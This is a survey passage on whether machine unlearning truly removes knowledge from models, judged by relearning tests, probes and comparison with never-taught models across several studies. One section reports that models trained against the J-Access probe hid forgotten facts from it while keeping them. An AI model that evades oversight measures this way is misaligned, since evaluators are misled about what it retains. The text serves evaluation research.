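Low accuracy on the forget set doesn't prove removal, since a model can stop giving answers that it still stores, as in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment. Accuracy can also be too low. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to remove 100 photographs of one person from a network that recognized ten celebrities. A network retrained without those photographs still got about 85% of them right, because it had learned the face from other pictures of the same person, so an unlearned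 network that gets all 100 wrong behaves unlike one that never saw them. Trying to remove the photographs by training on random labels also left the network unusually unsure about them, which could help an attacker identify them.

Golatkar and colleagues also measured relearning time, the number of passes through the forget set that a network needed to reduce its loss to a fixed threshold. They compared it with the time for a network retrained without the forget set. When the aim was to remove a whole person, raising the loss on that person's photographs produced 100% error on them, and using random labels produced about 90%. But both networks relearned the person very quickly. Their own methods add noise to weights that matter for the forget set but not for the rest of the data. Relearning then took longer, closer to the time for the retrained network, though error on the remaining training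 photographs rose from zero to about 3%.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning time is hard to interpret without a network retrained without the removed data for comparison, and retraining a large language model is usually too expensive. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that, without this comparison, the number of relearning steps does not show whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. If the relearning data includes the test facts, the model may be learning them again from that data.

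To solve this, they used facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on some and tested it on the others. Retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but, as with Hinton and Plaut's random pairs, it can't teach the model the facts it is tested on.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They retrained it on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. Their score was the recovery rate:

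accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method that left the model's other abilities nearly intact.

Deeb and Roger also taught the model random birthdays for invented people, then unlearned those. As a check, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays. It scored at most 31.2% on the test questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself taught it almost nothing about the tested birthdays. Two of the unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35% on the birthdays, which is a good result because guessing alone gives at least 25%. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which would make tests on invented facts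 too optimistic.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. And because Deeb and Roger report the best accuracy from up to six passes of retraining, the test measures whether knowledge comes back rather than how fast.

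### Identical outputs, different relearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model could match the outputs of one that was never taught a subject and still relearn that subject faster. They trained one small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

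Next, they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model. So the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from what remained in its weights.

The bilingual model had also seen twice as much text, which might have made it a faster learner in general. But the result was the same in an experiment on removing knowledge of multiplication and division, where the never-taught model received extra English text in place of problems of that kind.

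The third model suggested a way to make unlearning last: unlearn first, then train a fresh network to copy the unlearned model's outputs. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. If W is its weights and N is random noise, the copy starts from

(1 − α)W + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old weights to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. Raising α made relearning slower but required more training to repair the copy. At the strongest settings, relearning was as slow as in a model trained without the forget set, for 60–80% of the computation.

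The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion weights, on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The method slowed relearning but lowered the general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little text for the copying stage, only 0.015% of the amount used in pretraining.

### Predicting recovery without retraining

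Retraining takes time and computation, so Song and colleagues looked for a reliable way to predict its result. They studied 398 public models whose developers had used eight methods to make them unlearn facts about fictitious authors. Their measure, J-Access, translates activity in a model's middle layers into words and checks whether words from an unlearned fact rank among the top ten. A score of 0 matches a model that was never taught the facts, and a score of 1 matches the model before unlearning.

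The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more of the forgotten knowledge than the never-taught model did. Song and colleagues then retrained a subset of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. They gave the never-taught model the same retraining and subtracted its apparent recovery rate from those of the other models. Models with higher scores tended to recover more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.35. The correlation was only 0.18 among models whose outputs passed a standard forgetting test, which are the models for which an evaluator most needs a second test.

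The measure also became misleading when Song and colleagues trained models to lower it. The strongest training reduced the average score from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of facts that returned after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The models had learned to keep the words out of the activity that J-Access measures, without losing the facts. A low score is therefore weak evidence of removal if the developer trained the model to lower it.

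### How the result depends on the retraining

A relearning test is more direct, but its result depends on what the retraining contains and how long it lasts. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied both. They gave Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 requests in a row to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then retrained copies on different kinds and amounts of data:

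| Amount of data, relative to the forget set | Retrained on the forget set | Retrained on the retain set | Retrained on unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Nearly all the lost accuracy returned with enough data from the retain set, but an evaluator who had used only a tenth as much would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

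Some of this recovery probably has little to do with the forgotten documents. Unlearning had also ruined the model's performance on material it was supposed to keep, so retraining on any text may have restored general abilities that help with abstracts and code. A model that never saw the forget set might score well on it for the same reason, but the experiment doesn't include one. Another problem with the first column is that the model trained on the test material. In some other runs, accuracy after relearning rose above its original level, to as much as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations. A simpler possibility is that the model benefited from extra training on the forget set. Giving the original model the same extra training would test this.

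Failure to relearn can also mean that a model is broken. When Xu and colleagues used a much higher learning rate for unlearning, retraining on the whole forget set brought accuracy back to only 2.1%, but accuracy on the retain set was 1.8%, so the model had lost nearly everything. Fast recovery can also mislead. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes an image classifier that regained a forgotten class within four or five passes but misclassified every test image from the other classes. Researchers therefore need to report relearning speed together with performance on the retain set.

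Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to cause lasting forgetting without destroying the model. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised it only to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible" because they retrained only on the retain set or unrelated data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

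### Sentence form and topic

Retraining on data about a different subject can restore an unlearned fact. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, had a model unlearn ten fictitious authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. They retrained one copy on other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and another on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

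The researchers measured how similar two sentences are in form as

1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other / length of the longer one),

where each edit adds, removes or replaces one character. Average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the name questions about other authors and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. The name questions consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, they restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none. This is striking because those questions often contained the very names that the model had to produce.

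Yoon and colleagues think the cause is the fixed wording of the forget set. During unlearning, the model's loss rose more on stock phrases such as "the full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. Retraining on the same phrases with other names made the phrases likely again, and the model also began producing the forgotten names again.

Yoon and colleagues found that on-topic text loses most of its advantage in relearning when every retraining set gets the same number of updates and is judged by its best score at any step. In a test on Harry Potter, even meaningless placeholder text worked about as well as text about the characters. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, had suggested that topic was the main factor, but each retraining set was used for one full pass, so larger sets received more updates.

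Paraphrasing the forget set before unlearning made the names much harder to recover. After 50 unlearning steps, retraining on the name questions restored none of them. However, the paraphrasing also reduced the similarity between the forget set and the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. Unlearning may have removed the names more thoroughly, or the retraining questions may have been a worse match for the wording the model had unlearned. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would help separate these explanations.

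### Rankings and reference models

Some evaluators use relearning only to compare models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) gives every model the same small amount of retraining and ranks them by the results, without saying how resistant any one model is. Ranking is more cautious, but the order can also depend on the retraining data.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, compared unlearning methods by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete a forgotten answer from a short opening. These are average results for a model with about 3 billion weights. NPO penalizes the original answers, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set:

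| Model | Before retraining | After the retain set | After the forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught the forget set | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.108 | 0.175 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |

RMU looks better than NPO before retraining and after retraining on the forget set, but far worse after retraining on a mixture of both sets. Testing only with the forget set would therefore give the wrong ranking for anyone concerned about retraining on the mixture.

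The never-taught model stays below 0.09 throughout, so little of the increase in the other rows can come from fresh learning. On some other datasets, fresh learning can explain more of the recovery. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) measures how well image classifiers can relearn a removed class, then subtracts the score of a matched model that never saw the class, because general visual features alone can make a class easy to learn. On two common image datasets, many unlearned classifiers recovered better than the matched model. On a third, Tiny-ImageNet, more of them recovered no better than the matched model, so their relearning was not evidence that the class was still stored.
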